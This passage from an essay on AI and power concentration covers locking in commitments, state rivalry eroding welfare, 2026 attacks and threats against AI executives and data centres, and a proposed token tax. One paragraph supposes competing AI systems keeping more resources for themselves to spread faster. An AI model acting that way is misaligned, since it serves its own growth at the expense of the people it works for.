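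Mohseni objects that someone still has to enforce the law once the public has lost its leverage. The enforcer might be another AI, or a rule built into the AI itself, so people's safety would depend on how designers had built these systems. Mohseni therefore recommends settling the terms while the public can still bargain, because a party that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep them later. Nineteenth-century elites had the same difficulty and solved it by extending the vote. AI could provide another solution, since Forethought thinks advanced AI could make some commitments permanently binding. But it could also make bad commitments permanent, so Forethought wants new laws and institutions to lapse unless later governments renew them.

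### Rivals amid plenty

Competition between states or companies could recreate scarcity, because relative power stays scarce even when goods are abundant. A government that thinks a rival is spending everything on AI may see each welfare payment as a loss of strength. Suppose two powers start at the same size and would otherwise grow equally fast, but one gives 5 per cent of its resources to the public each year and the other gives nothing. After 20 years, the generous one is about 36 per cent as large as its rival (0.95²⁰).

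Mohseni finds a similar problem among competing AI systems. Systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, unless their expected penalty is at least as large as what the generous ones give away. If companies behaved the same way and generous ones gave away 5 per cent of their resources, a regulator who caught half of the others would have to take at least 10 per cent of theirs. Countries have no comparable regulator above them. Generous rivals may also each leave the others to pay, as European towns once did with poor relief.

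Rivalry would also bring back fear. If people withdraw concern only from those they fear, an elite afraid of a foreign rival might still treat its own population well and even seek its support. Rulers used to need that support to raise mass armies, but they would gain less from it if machines did the fighting. The elite might also accuse critics at home of helping the enemy.

Rivals could agree to slow down instead. Forethought argues that American and Chinese leaders would both dislike an extremely rapid upheaval, because people at the top have a lot to lose from a new world order. Each country could limit how many power stations it built, watch whether the other did the same, and abandon the limit if the other didn't. A similar agreement on software would be much harder, because software is easier to improve in secret.

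### Public anger in 2026

AI leaders were far from feeling safe in 2026. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with a Molotov cocktail in April, and that a second attack, with gunfire, followed within three days. That month, 13 bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

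Online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May, according to the security firm Liferaft, cited in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). The article also reports several threats against Anthropic's staff. One man entered the company's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". In July, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that executives were reconsidering how they talked about their products.

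Some of this anger is not economic. The man accused of throwing the Molotov cocktail, who has pleaded not guilty, was probably afraid that AI would cause human extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). A guaranteed income would not remove that fear. Opponents of data centres often object to their use of energy and water, and others worry about jobs or surveillance.

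Protecting a few people is cheap for a large company. Lin reports that Meta provided about $22.5 million for the security of Mark Zuckerberg and his family in 2025, excluding private flights. This was roughly one dollar in every 9,000 of the company's revenue of about $200 billion that year. Anthropic spent $2.75 million on security for its chief executive, more than four times his salary. AlterNet reports that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's security firm $4 million, twice as much as two years earlier. Data centres and power lines are much harder to protect, and The Soufan Center (2026) found that sabotage of data centres was the most common threat online.

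New Kerala's *Sam Altman's Home Attacked Amid Rising AI Anxiety, Family Shaken* (2026) reports that Altman linked the attack to public anxiety about AI and called for wider sharing of the technology and democratic control over it. He may have spoken out of concern, fear or both, but his statement did not transfer any money or power.

The American government has treated some opposition to AI as a security problem. Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from federal and regional security agencies on what they regard as an emerging threat. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reports that critics fear the authorities will surveil peaceful opponents or treat them as criminals.

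In September President Donald Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors" to beware. Two days later, the Justice Department reminded the public that unregistered foreign agents could go to prison. The department's warning did not mention AI and promised to protect free speech, according to *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026). In a Gallup survey cited in the same article, 71 per cent of Americans, including 63 per cent of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area. Trump was therefore describing a majority position as a foreign plot, much as Buchanan and Powell would expect of a leader who wants people to see their fellow citizens as enemies.

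These reactions come from a period when most people still work and vote, so they are not evidence of how an elite would treat people it neither needed nor feared. They do suggest that the elite could come to fear people before they become superfluous. That fear could harden the elite's attitudes or lead to concessions while the public still has leverage.

The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would be one such concession. They call it a token tax, after the small units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. Countries would collect it where people use the AI, so even countries without AI companies would have some revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They recognise that the countries with the leading AI companies might try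 to block it. Most of an AI-empowered elite would probably live in those countries.
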